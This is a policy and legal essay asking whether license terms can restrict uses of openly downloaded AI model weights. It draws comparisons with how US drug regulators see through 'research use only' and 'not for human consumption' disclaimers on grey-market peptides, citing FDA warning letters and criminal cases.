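# Whether use-restriction labels can govern openly released AI model weights

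## The two kinds of label and what each is meant to do

A use-restriction label is a statement, on or alongside a product, that rules out certain uses. Two kinds of company rely on such labels. Companies that publish artificial intelligence (AI) models for anyone to download often attach a license that forbids, for example, developing weapons or impersonating real people. Companies that sell unapproved peptides and designer drugs print "research use only" or "not for human consumption" on the packet.

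The two kinds of label are worded alike but serve opposite purposes. A drug seller uses the label as a disclaimer, denying a use that many customers intend, and that often brings in the money, to stay outside the rules on medicines or banned drugs. A model developer uses the license as a prohibition, to try to stop other people from using the model in certain ways. If every customer obeyed the label, sellers of injectable peptides would presumably lose most of their trade, while a developer would lose very little if every user kept to the license. US drug law has dealt with these disclaimers since the 1980s, whereas the campaign for use restrictions in AI licenses began only in 2019, so the drug-law record is the place to look for evidence.

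### Weights, and what happens after a download

*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, defines an AI model's weights as the numerical settings that the model learns during training and that shape how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while open-weight developers publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. The guide distinguishes open weights from open-source software, which generally comes under standard licenses that grant broad rights, whereas open weights often come with terms the developer wrote specifically for them.

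Running a downloaded model can take little effort. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta designed it to run on a laptop. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a walk-through by Hugging Face, which hosts the files, shows users how to start the model on their own machines with one command and then chat with it in a browser. The walk-through also covers fine-tuning, further training that changes how a model behaves. The lighter kind needs a single data-center graphics chip.

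When a developer hosts a model itself, every prompt passes through its systems, and its staff can log the prompt, block it or close the account. They can't do any of this with a downloaded copy. Cooley's lawyers told corporate readers that an open-weight model can run entirely inside systems the customer controls, and that the job of monitoring use then passes to the customer. This gives a hospital or a bank more privacy, but it also means that the only person in a position to monitor misuse is the person misusing the model.

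Recall fails for a similar reason. A developer can remove the file from its own page, but existing copies keep working. Some licenses do contain recall terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the license of anyone in breach, who must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". In its Open RAIL-M license, the research collaboration BigScience (2022) went further and reserved a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". Neither license includes a mechanism for carrying out these terms. Meta depends on the licensee to delete the files, and BigScience has no channel through which to restrict the use of weights stored on someone else's computer.

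### Peptides, analogue drugs and their disclaimers

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. The body makes many of them, and some are approved medicines, including insulin and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. The grey market sells others. Abels (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists BPC-157 and TB-500, which promoters recommend for healing muscle and tissue, and CJC-1295, which they recommend for muscle, sleep and cognition. Users inject most of these substances, and most of the evidence on their safety and benefits comes from animal studies.

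Before 2024, many US pharmacists could prepare such peptides to order on a doctor's prescription. In late 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), citing safety, recategorized more than a dozen of them so that pharmacies could no longer prepare them. Online retailers then sold them, advertising the health benefits but adding a line that called the product a research chemical, "research use only", or not for human consumption. Abels reports that shoppers bought the vials and injected themselves anyway. This is a grey market, meaning that the products are sold openly but lack the approval their real use requires.

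The research label does have a lawful home. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a drug intended solely for laboratory animals or for tests in vitro (outside a living body) escapes the requirements for investigational drugs, provided the shipper follows a separate shipping rule. FindLaw reproduces that rule. The package must carry a caution that ends "Not for use in humans". The shipper must also:

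- use due diligence to assure that the recipient regularly conducts such tests and that this shipment will go to them;
- keep records of the recipient's name and address and of the date, quantity and batch of each shipment, for two years in the case of ordinary drugs;
- assure the return of unused supplies when the work stops, or authorize another way of disposing of them that exposes no one to risk.

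The FDA can end the permission if someone uses the drug for anything other than genuine research. The printed label is the smallest part of the lawful arrangement, which depends mostly on the shipper knowing the customer. A retailer who sends vials to any shopper with a payment card uses the label without meeting the shipper's duties.

Analogue drugs are substances similar in structure and effect to a banned drug but absent from the banned list. Joseph Rannazzisi, then a senior official at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), told a US Senate caucus that clandestine chemists had altered the molecules of controlled drugs since the 1970s to keep the effect and avoid criminal liability (*Statement of Joseph T. Rannazzisi*, 2013). Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Under the Act, courts treat an analogue like a drug in the most restricted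 class, but only "to the extent intended for human consumption".

That phrase gave sellers their label, because the Act does not apply if nobody is supposed to swallow or smoke the product. According to Rannazzisi, by 2013 gas stations and convenience stores were openly selling these drugs as incense, bath salts, plant food, jewelry cleaner and snail repellent, all with the disclaimer. The DEA's *Bath Salts* fact sheet lists "research chemicals" among the disguises. Rannazzisi testified for the enforcement side, but his reading of the motive is hard to dispute, because the synthetic cannabinoids in "herbal incense" have no scent.

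Both disclaimers are therefore aimed at a legal test that depends on a product's intended use. They are meant for the regulator rather than the buyer, and they work only if the regulator has to accept the seller's stated use. US drug law does not require that, because officials may infer the intended use from all the evidence.

### What model licenses forbid

A developer's list of forbidden uses is usually called an acceptable use policy. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model, or let others use it, for a long list of purposes. These range from broad categories, such as breaking the law or deceiving people, to specific ones, such as "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" and "Impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". Meta also prohibits military use, espionage, malicious code, fake reviews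 and the deliberate removal of safety measures.

Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) carry a similar list in an attachment. BigScience's has thirteen entries. For example, a user may not exploit or harm minors, publish the model's output without making clear that a machine produced it, or use the model for fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. The differences between the lists matter to honest users. BigScience forbids using the model "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exception for doctors, while Meta forbids only the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of medicine. A clinic's advice service could therefore breach BigScience's license while complying with Meta's policy. Meta's policy also names weapons, which BigScience's license covers only through its general ban on unlawful use.

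*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the widest comparison of such lists. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) Klyman recorded the uses explicitly forbidden in 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Bans on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children were each banned in 21. Weapons were named in only seven policies, and medical advice in eight. Anthropic's list was the longest, with 69 entries, while Writer's had 14.

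The figure for weapons is low partly because Klyman counted a restriction only where a policy used nearly identical wording, so a general ban on illegal acts did not count as a ban on illegal weapons. The sample included only developers that had a policy, and Klyman notes that many of the tens of other developers had none.

Twelve of the 30 developers published the weights of their main model. According to Klyman's list, five of the twelve kept their restrictions in a model license, three in a standalone policy, and four in general terms of service. Relying on terms of service looks weak for open weights, since someone who gets the file from a third party may never see the terms on the developer's website. But the count of four may overstate the problem, because Klyman checked terms of service first and turned to licenses only where those terms held no restrictions. Some of the four may also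 have had license terms.

### How developers make the terms binding

Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model and the uses it is not meant for, but Klyman notes that the card is not an enforceable contract. To bind users to a list of forbidden uses, a developer has to put the list in an agreement.

Meta's Llama 3.2 license requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, which is "hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". A person accepts both the license and the policy by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeats these clauses. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the license.

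RAILs emphasize that last step more. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL initiative, the group behind these licenses, defines them by two features: they restrict certain uses, and they require everyone who redistributes the model to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. BigScience requires each distributor to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any later agreement. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have neither feature. A related license for code-writing models, reproduced in the ScanCode LicenseDB, makes obeying the restrictions "a condition to the grants", so a user who breaks them is meant to lose the permission the license gives, though a court might not enforce any of these terms.

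The initiative first wrote such licenses for source code and finished software. It then helped BigScience write one for BLOOM, a large language model, and in August 2022 BigScience adapted that text into a general license for other models. Acceptable use policies are older. Websites, schools, employers and public libraries used them long before AI developers did, and Klyman mentions libraries that forbid printing untraceable guns on their 3D printers. In all those settings, the owner of the equipment can shut the user out. AI policies assume the developer can do the same. Klyman describes their typical penalties as a limit on the number of queries or a ban on the account, but a person running downloaded weights has no account.

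These texts also protect the developer. A Llama licensee must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from the licensee's use of the model. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Klyman describes developers as shielding themselves from liability for misuse. In this respect, a model license resembles a "not for human consumption" label, since both give the supplier wording to cite when something goes wrong.

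### Terms that serve other purposes

Safety restrictions share the page with terms that have little to do with safety.

Non-commercial terms allow research and forbid business use. According to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, Meta released the first Llama under such terms in February 2023 and allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July.

That change also brought a limit on company size. Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 terms required any organization with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate license. The later Llama licenses keep this limit and apply it only to the calendar month before the model's release, so a company that exceeds it afterwards does not need to ask. Alibaba set a limit of 100 million users for its Qwen-VL model.

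Geographic terms withhold rights based on location. For example, Meta does not license the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there. They may still use products that others have built on these models.

Other terms limit competition. Llama 2's terms prohibited using the model to improve rival language models, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates barred users of its Falcon 180B model from offering it to others as an online service.

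A license can thus look restrictive but do little about dangerous use, or the reverse. Commercial terms are probably easier to police than terms on dangerous use, because a company with 700 million users is easy to identify and has lawyers who read licenses. Developers can also drop all of these terms, as Meta did when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

### Four questions for any label

Labels can have some effect without enforcement. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy just because it exists. Whether a label matters for people who would not follow it voluntarily depends on four separate questions.

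1. Is there an enforceable rule behind it? Behind a drug label stands a statute, which applies whatever the seller prints. A model license has to supply its own rule, through contract or copyright, and as of April 2024 nobody had tested in court the use restrictions in RAILs.

2. Does the rule reach the person who misuses the product? Drug regulators can concentrate on the seller, who chose the label and makes the money. A license is directed at the user, who may have received the model third-hand, without the license file.

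3. Can anyone see the misuse? A peptide retailer has to advertise in order to sell. A person with a model on a home computer does not, and Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations, which helps only if somebody else has noticed one.

4. Can anyone stop or punish the person responsible? A drug business needs stock, deliveries and a way to take payment, and an authority can interrupt each of them. A user who already has the weights needs only a computer and electricity, so action has to fall on the person, once someone has identified them, or on whatever service they use to spread the results.

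## How drug regulators prove intended use despite the label

US law classifies a substance as a drug largely by its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease" and articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. The same liquid can therefore fall inside or outside the Act. The FDA gives an example in the Federal Register (2021), where it published and explained its current rule on intended use. Silicone sold for industrial purposes is outside the agency's jurisdiction, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected liquid silicone to enlarge people's breasts and buttocks.

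Sellers can try to exploit such a definition by denying the intention. The FDA's answer is a regulation about evidence, 21 CFR 201.128.

### From intended use to an unapproved new drug

The regulation equates intended use with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. In practice, this is the purpose a reasonable observer would infer, whatever the seller says. Evidence can come from the seller's label claims, advertising, or other spoken or written statements, from the product's design or composition, or from the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances include the product being sold or used, with the seller's knowledge, for a purpose that appears in neither the label nor the advertising. The provision on circumstances dates from 1952.

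The FDA argues that if only promotional claims counted as evidence of intended use, a company could escape regulation by omitting them or by adding a false statement such as "not for human use".

Once the FDA has established that a product is a drug, the product counts as a "new drug" if it is not generally recognized as safe and effective for the uses its labeling prescribes, recommends or suggests. Nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an FDA-approved application. Grey-market peptide sellers have no approved applications, so nearly the whole dispute is about intended use. The FDA does not have to show that any particular customer injected the product, or that it hurt anyone.

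### One warning letter, piece by piece

On August 24, 2026, the FDA wrote to a peptide seller in Boynton Beach, Florida, about seven of its products (*Royal Peptides LLC*, 2026). They include semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic; tirzepatide, the active ingredient of the weight-loss drug Zepbound; and retatrutide, which is still in clinical trials. Royal marketed its products "for research use only" and "not for human or animal consumption". The FDA responded to both statements in a footnote, writing that evidence from the company's website, which it had reviewed in July, established that the products were intended for human use.

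- **Health claims.** A page comparing tirzepatide with retatrutide listed "Promotes sustainable weight loss" and reduced appetite among the benefits of tirzepatide. It added that people in studies had lost up to 22.5% of their body weight over 72 weeks. These claims bring the product within the statutory definition, because a product sold to reduce appetite and weight is intended to affect the body.
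- **Dosing and injection.** The same page offered "Once-weekly injection for convenience" with tirzepatide and once-weekly dosing with retatrutide. A weekly injection is convenient for a patient and irrelevant to a dish of cells. Other sellers have gone further. A post by a law firm, Kelley Drye's *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes*, quotes a schedule that the FDA found on another site: "Start: 0.25 mg weekly; titrate up to 2.5 mg weekly".
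- **A "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator".** Calculators of this kind usually tell the user how much liquid to draw into a syringe for a given dose.
- **Bacteriostatic water.** This is sterile water with a preservative, which users mix with the powdered peptide before injecting it. The FDA reasoned that the water, the guide and the calculator together provided "the means to prepare an injectable drug for human administration".
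- **Summaries of research.** The page for PT-141 mentioned clinical trials for a sexual-desire disorder and gave the titles of papers on erectile dysfunction.

Some of these items are weaker evidence than others. A laboratory might well buy sterile water or use a calculator for dilutions, so both prove little unless they appear beside a promise of weight loss and a weekly schedule. The weakest item is probably the page for tesamorelin, a peptide that stimulates the release of growth hormone. The FDA quoted Royal's statement that the product "is categorized under growth-signaling research", which an ordinary chemical supplier could also print. The statement looks incriminating mainly because of the rest of the site, which included a page promoting a tesamorelin blend for research into "body composition".

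The amount of evidence the FDA relies on varies from letter to letter. In the FDA's *Gram Peptides* (2026), the agency concluded that Gram intended its water for injection too, because Gram sold it beside powders that have to be dissolved before injection. That made the water an unapproved new drug. The agency reasoned the same way about a Dallas seller's water in the FDA's *TXP Innovations LLC dba Tex Peptides* (2026). Statements on the company's website, such as "Prostamax for Enlarged Prostate", were enough in the FDA's *Wholesale Peptide* (2026), which mentions no water, calculator or dosing schedule.

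Some sellers openly advertise health benefits despite a research-only label. Pink Pony Peptides labeled its products for laboratory research while telling shoppers that retatrutide helped the body "torch fat", according to the FDA's *Lovega LLC dba Pink Pony Peptides* (2026). Others present the benefits as research findings. The FDA's *Pinnacle Professional Research dba Pinnacle Peptides* (2025) describes a seller of muscle-building compounds called SARMs, whose page said "Literature supports the evidence" that one of them increases muscle mass and strength. The FDA treated that as a drug claim too because, in its view, presenting a benefit as a research finding does not change what the seller is telling the customer.

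A warning letter is an allegation, however. The FDA gave Royal fifteen business days to respond, invited information showing that the products were lawful, and warned that it might seek seizure or an injunction. The FDA can send such a letter without a judge's approval, so its reasoning carries more weight where courts have accepted it.

### When a disclaimer reaches a jury

In *USA v. Shontay Dessart*, Judge Sykes (2016) described a closely similar case. Dessart sold the active ingredients of Viagra, Cialis and other prescription drugs online from his home in Wisconsin. The website and the bottles carried the words "for research only". Agents who searched the house found flavorings, colorings and materials for making chewable tablets, which are unusual supplies for a research chemical business. Customers also testified at the trial.

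In instructions quoted in the Federal Register, the trial judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about the seller's intention. They did not have to accept the seller's own statements if other evidence conflicted with them. The jury convicted Dessart on all 23 counts.

The disclaimer also served as evidence that Dessart intended to mislead. Selling a misbranded drug (roughly, one with false or inadequate labeling) is normally a misdemeanor that requires no proof of intent to deceive. It becomes a felony if the seller meant to defraud or mislead, and the appeals courts agree that intent to mislead the FDA is enough. The long disclaimer on Dessart's site discussed the Act and its ban on unapproved new drugs. Sykes took this as evidence that Dessart knew his obligations and was trying to evade them, and saw no other explanation for a research label on drugs sold for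 people to take.

Judge Murphy (2016) upheld misbranding convictions in *United States v. James Robert Carlson* against people who ran a shop in Duluth, Minnesota. The shop marked its goods "not for human consumption", but the staff knew that customers took them as drugs. Prosecutors have also used this method successfully against peptide sellers. In July 2026, a federal judge sentenced one whose sites carried the disclaimer "for research purposes only" (Department of Justice, 2026).

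Companies have objected that much of the speech the government uses against them is truthful, such as an accurate description of a clinical trial, and that the First Amendment protects it. The FDA replies that the offense is distributing an unapproved drug, and that the speech is evidence of purpose, as it is in many other areas of law. The agency cites federal decisions that accept this argument, including a 2019 appeals ruling on e-cigarettes. The objection is especially weak for peptide sellers, because the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that promotes an illegal sale.

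### Knowledge, and what the 2021 amendment protects

A seller's knowledge of how customers use a product is harder to use as evidence of intended use, because respectable drug companies have such knowledge too. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, known as off-label use, and manufacturers often find out about it.

The old regulation handled this badly. Its final sentence, which Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule* quotes in part, required a manufacturer to supply adequate labeling for another use if it knew its product was "to be used for conditions, purposes, or uses other than" those it was offered for. Read literally, the sentence could have obliged a company to label a drug for a use the FDA had never approved, merely because doctors had adopted that use.

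The FDA proposed dropping the sentence in 2015. In 2017 it issued a version that referred to the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and the agency never let it take effect. The current version, which dates from September 1, 2021, removed the old sentence and named "design or composition" as a source of evidence. It also treats the seller's statements the same way as other evidence. Under the earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of "intended uses"* (2010), intent "is determined by such persons' expressions or may be shown by the circumstances" of distribution.

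The amendment also added a proviso for companies that know about off-label use. Its limits matter a great deal for peptides:

- The product must be an approved drug. (The matching rule for medical devices covers those that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, and those exempt from premarket notification.)
- The knowledge must be that health care providers are prescribing or using the product in an unapproved way. The FDA describes these as people licensed or otherwise authorized by a state to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally. Shoppers who inject themselves are not on the list.
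- The proviso only stops the FDA from relying *solely* on that knowledge. The agency may still combine it with other evidence.

In a footnote, the FDA says its position applies only to products already lawfully marketed for at least one medical use, so the proviso does not help a peptide retailer. This is true even for tirzepatide, the active ingredient of an approved medicine, because approval covers a particular company's product and no application was in effect for Royal's vials.

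Knowledge alone is not always enough to prove the intent of someone selling an unapproved product. The regulation says that such knowledge *may* show intent, and leaves its weight to whoever decides the facts. Lawyers for the industry dislike that openness. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) argued that the amendment replaced a standard based primarily on claims with a "potentially standardless" one that rests on an unexplained idea of relevance. The FDA maintains that it only wrote down its existing practice, and that courts routinely judge intent without finding the task hopelessly vague. Sidley's objection seems fair for a company with an approved drug and a borderline sales presentation, but much weaker for a website that sells a weekly weight-loss injection as a laboratory chemical.

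### When "research use only" is lawful

The exemption for laboratory shipments, described earlier, lets genuine research suppliers ship substances not approved as medicines, provided they check the recipient and keep records. Meeting these duties also helps a supplier under the intended-use rule. If it turns away private buyers and can name the laboratory behind each order, it has evidence that its label is true.

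Diagnostic products, which are reagents, instruments and test systems for examining samples such as blood, have separate rules in 21 CFR 809.10(c). US law generally regulates them as medical devices. While a product is in the laboratory research phase and its maker does not represent it as an effective diagnostic, its labeling must carry the statement "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A second statement, "For Investigational Use Only", covers products being tested before full commercial marketing. For example, a maker could sell a research-only reagent to a hospital's research group for studying a protein, but could not promote it for diagnosing the hospital's patients.

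For diagnostic tests, the government itself requires the label, which describes a real stage in a product's development. The label still does not override other evidence, because the device rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* also depends on objective intent. Copying the label's wording does not help a peptide seller, because a vial of powder for injection is not a diagnostic test.

### The seller who makes no claims

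The letters to Royal and Pink Pony are fairly easy cases because the companies supplied the evidence themselves. A more careful seller might list only each peptide's name, weight, purity and price beneath a research-use-only label. It would make no health claims, offer no calculator or dosing advice, and sell no water, but it would let anyone with a payment card order.

The government would still have some evidence, starting with the substance itself. In one 1963 case, honey became a drug because the seller claimed it cured diseases. The FDA contrasts honey with products that act strongly on the body, and argues that the absence of claims does not automatically exempt such products from its authority. A peptide best known for causing weight loss is closer to those products than to honey, but it also has real laboratory uses, so its composition alone leaves some doubt about its intended use.

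A seller's customers would probably matter more than the label. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, the manufacturer said it did not intend them for medical procedures. The court found that it did, partly because its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use. A peptide seller's orders could be equally strong evidence if hundreds went to home addresses and hardly any to laboratories. Investigators could also look at package sizes, emails to suppliers, and messages from customers asking about side effects. Deleting awkward material from a website may not protect the seller, since the FDA has cited an importer's edits to its site and blog as evidence that the importer was hiding the true use.

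The closest court case involving another product is probably *United States v. Travia* (2001), about people selling balloons of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) in the parking lot of a rock concert. The balloons had no labels, but the court reasoned that the sellers did not need any because buyers knew from the setting what they were getting. The lack of labeling might even strengthen the government's case. However, the court was assuming that the government's allegations were true, and we can infer less about customers from a shopping website than from a concert parking lot.

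Two other decisions cited in the Federal Register are also not exact matches. In 1985 a federal appeals court looked at the "overall circumstances" and held that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the vendor intended them as substitutes for cocaine. In *United States v. Johnson* (2006), the defendant had distributed a cough-medicine ingredient for recreational use, and five customers died within four months. He was sentenced to 77 months, but he had pleaded guilty, so no jury had to infer his intent from silence.

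An article in The National Law Review argues, however, that apart from a few cases with unusual facts, courts have decided intended use by looking at the maker's promotional claims, and it quotes a federal appeals court in support. In 2000, in a case about the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco, the Supreme Court majority declined to decide whether intended use depends on such claims. Four dissenting justices would have sided with the agency, noting that the Act uses the word "intended" and not "claimed".

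None of these rulings decides the case of a peptide seller that says nothing about human use. The government would probably win against one that ships injectable weight-loss compounds to anyone who orders, because such a seller would struggle to name the researchers it supposedly serves. It would have a weaker case against a seller that makes some effort to screen buyers. Silence does not make the sale lawful, but it makes the violation slower and more expensive to prove. An FDA employee can assemble a case like Royal's by reading a website, whereas a case against a silent seller might require undercover purchases, customer records or a search like the one at Dessart's house.

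### The same test for a model developer

The FDA's test can apply to software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating disease, because such software may count as a medical device, but it does not apply to AI models in general. A legislature could borrow the test and make it an offense to release a model intended for a forbidden use, such as producing sexual images of real people without their consent.

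Prosecutors would start with what the developer had said. Sample prompts that name celebrities, or an advertisement promising to undress anyone in a photo, would be evidence of intended use, as Royal's weight-loss claims were. The model's design could matter too, for instance if the developer had trained it on matched pairs of clothed and naked photographs. So could how the developer released it, such as by publishing the weights on a forum devoted to such images, together with a script for collecting photos from a person's social media account. Like the bacteriostatic water, the script would be harmless alone but would point to the intended use when supplied with everything else the user needs. A license clause forbidding that use would carry very little weight against this evidence.

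Most developers would easily pass this test, because a general-purpose language or image model has many lawful uses, its developer advertises those uses, and nothing in its design is specific to the forbidden one.

Any developer with a popular model must expect some people to misuse it, and the 2021 proviso, read literally, would not help, because no agency has approved the model for anything. Still, knowing that some users will break the rules is very different from running a business that depends on their doing so. A court that applied the test sensibly would want evidence of more than the developer's knowledge that some misuse will occur.

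When a company sends doctors specific safety warnings about an unapproved use to reduce the risk to patients, the FDA does not treat those warnings as evidence that the company intends the use. This practice suggests that AI developers should be able to publish warnings about misuse without creating evidence against themselves. A published test showing that a model can write malicious code would deserve similar treatment, unless the developer also used the result as a selling point.

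Safeguards in AI models are harder to compare with locked functions in medical software. The FDA notes that its review may not examine a function that a company has built in but locked, because the company needs authorization before unlocking it. This works because the company controls the lock. With an open-weight model, a user may be able to remove a safeguard by further training, without permission. The safeguard would still be good evidence of what the developer intended, but much poorer evidence of how people will use the model.

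Under the drug rule, a product's intended use can also change after it leaves the manufacturer. A distributor who intends a different use from its supplier's takes on the labeling duties for that use. Under a similar rule for AI, someone who retrained a general model to undress people in photos and advertised the result would be responsible for that purpose, and the original developer normally would not. The test could therefore apply to specialized models and the businesses that promote them. It would not apply to a person who downloads a general model and misuses it at home, because that person supplies nothing to anyone. A prosecutor would need a law against the conduct itself.

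## What enforcement did to the peptide market

The FDA can often show that a seller intends its "research use only" vials for injection, but the record since late 2024 gives little sign that enforcement has shrunk the trade. The agency warned sellers in batches, federal judges sent at least three people to prison, and Americans kept buying. Then, in October 2026, the government changed course and said it would let pharmacies make six popular peptides.

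### Three batches of warning letters

The FDA sent its first batch of letters on December 10, 2024, to four online retailers (Prime Peptides, Summit Research Peptides, Swisschems and Xcel Research) about unapproved weight-loss drugs, including versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide. All four used research labels. The agency contrasted those labels with claims on the companies' own websites and social media pages, according to the industry news site BioSpace.

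Compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs to order, could legally copy tirzepatide while it was in short supply. In October the FDA had declared the shortage over, and the pharmacies sued to keep making the drug. The agency was therefore warning illegal suppliers just as it tried to close a legal source, and some of the pharmacies' customers would presumably have turned to the websites.

The largest batch of letters came in September 2025. *Regulatory Watch*, an anonymous web page and therefore a weak source, reports more than 50. They went mainly to compounding pharmacies and manufacturers in the GLP-1 drug market, which includes Ozempic, rather than to shops that used research labels. Counting them as action against the label would make that campaign look several times bigger than it was.

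In August 2026 the FDA wrote to five more online sellers: NuScience Peptides, Royal Peptides, Peptide Partners, Peak Performance Peptides and Tex Peptides. In Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026), lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte noted that the FDA had moved beyond weight-loss drugs to tesamorelin and ipamorelin. They also noted that none of the letters mentioned BPC-157 or the five other peptides that an FDA advisory committee had backed the month before.

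The December and August batches cover nine sellers. Gram, Wholesale Peptide, Pink Pony and Pinnacle, from the previous section, bring the total to 13. The FDA may have warned others, so 13 is a minimum. The total is also hard to interpret because nobody seems to have counted how many such websites exist.

### What warned sellers did next

Nobody appears to have tracked how many of the warned companies closed, how many reopened under a new name, and how many lost their customers to a newer site.

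The FDA warned Matthew Kawa, who ran Paradigm Peptides, in 2020 and again in 2022 that he was selling unapproved drugs. He kept selling them until 2024, according to the US attorney's announcement of his sentence, which a local radio station published (Federighi (2026), in *Illinois Man and Indiana Woman Sentenced*). Between 2019 and 2024 he sold to more than 54,000 customers, in every US state and more than 80 countries.

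A single case like this is a biased sample, because prosecutors are likely to choose sellers who ignored their letters, while a company that shut down quietly leaves no court record. Still, Kawa's case shows that a letter does not stop a business whose owner is willing to take the risk. He was sentenced six years after his first letter.

The 2023 restriction on pharmacies also did not stop online sales. Ana Santos Rutschman, a professor of health law at Villanova University, wrote in Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s HHS is letting pharmacies sell 6 unproven peptides* (2026) that Americans had been buying these products online for over a decade and could continue to do so after the restriction. The restriction applied to the pharmacies that the FDA could most easily find, and left buyers with sellers who were already ignoring the rules.

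### Two prosecutions

Kawa and his sister, who worked at the site that packed and shipped the orders, pleaded guilty to introducing unapproved new drugs into interstate commerce with intent to defraud and mislead. Kawa also admitted illegal importing. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in South Bend, Indiana, sentenced him to 70 months in prison and entered a $5 million judgment against him, equal to his proceeds. His sister got 16 months. The judge ordered both to pay $78,317.52 in restitution, a tiny share of what customers had spent.

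The research label played a small part in the government's public account. US Attorney Adam Mildred described a long list of lies to customers and did not mention a disclaimer. Kawa and his employees said the business was registered with the FDA, made its products in its own US laboratories and tested them. In fact, Kawa imported the products from China, India and elsewhere in Asia and did not test them. Many of the muscle-building SARMs he sold turned out to be testosterone. CBS News' *In the unbridled online marketplace for peptides, one vendor is sentenced* (2026) likewise attributes the sentence to the judge's findings that the business deceived customers and sold products adulterated with steroids.

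The McDermott lawyers treat it as a research-label case "combined with outright fraud", which is fair. The underlying offense was selling drugs without approval, and the label was no defense. But the lies and the testosterone probably explain much more of the sentence's length.

In the smaller Michigan case, a judge in Grand Rapids sentenced Brandon Piper on July 23, 2026, to 21 months, out of a possible five years, for conspiring to introduce misbranded drugs with intent to defraud and mislead. Stevens (2026), in *Gobles Man Sentenced on Federal Drug Trafficking Charges Involving Foreign Peptides*, reported that prosecutors accused Piper of importing unapproved and misbranded prescription drugs, including peptides, into the US from China. He allegedly sold them through a Canadian website and his own site, Milestone Purity, between October 2023 and May 2025.

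Labeling was more central to this case, because misbranding is a labeling offense and Piper meant to mislead the FDA, among others. But the scheme was also an import operation, and the charge still required intent to deceive. Stevens mentions no adulterated products.

Neither case is much of a guide to what would happen to a more careful seller who declares imports honestly, tests the stock and tells customers where it came from, but keeps the research label. That seller would still be breaking the law by selling unapproved drugs for people to inject. But a prosecutor would have far less evidence to show a jury and might prefer to pursue someone like Kawa. Kawa also pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how much legal protection his label gave him.

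### Where the label does bind

The research label has a stronger effect on people with a professional license to lose. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, a trade group, told state pharmacy boards that an ingredient for compounding must not carry the words "Research use only" or "Not for human use". A pharmacist who makes an injection from a powder labeled this way breaks the rules because of the label, while a private buyer can ignore it without legal risk from the pharmacy board.

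State medical boards have applied similar pressure to doctors. In June 2026 the Alabama board issued a notice about prescribing research-grade peptides, reminding physicians that they must get drugs and ingredients from suppliers that the state's pharmacy board permits. A doctor who injects patients with peptides from a research website therefore risks a disciplinary case, and the board does not need to prove anything about the seller's intentions.

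This is probably the closest parallel in the peptide record to how a model license affects a hospital or a bank. The written terms are effective because the reader has something to lose and someone is checking for compliance.

### How many people use these products

The data on use are poor, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the size of the market before or after the letters. The best evidence concerns BPC-157. *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* (Maxmen, 2026) describes a preprint based on a search of millions of anonymized electronic health records. The search found more than 1,000 people who had told doctors since 2020 that they had used BPC-157, and it showed that use was growing, particularly among white men.

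The true number must be far higher. Paradigm alone had 54,000 customers, although they bought a range of products and some lived abroad. Many people who inject a research chemical will not mention it at a checkup, and those who do may not be typical users. The growth is also uncertain, because patients may have become more willing to tell their doctors as peptides became fashionable.

Reports differ somewhat on where users get BPC-157. Lapid (2026), in *Use of untested 'Wolverine' peptide backed by RFK Jr. on the rise*, covered what appears to be the same study for Reuters. Patients in that study most commonly got the drug from a compounding pharmacy or a grey-market vendor. Gounder (2026), a physician and journalist, writes in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* that almost all users buy from online vendors that sell it under research labels. Gounder is describing users in general,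 whereas health records probably overcount people who went through a pharmacy, since those people are more likely to have involved a doctor.

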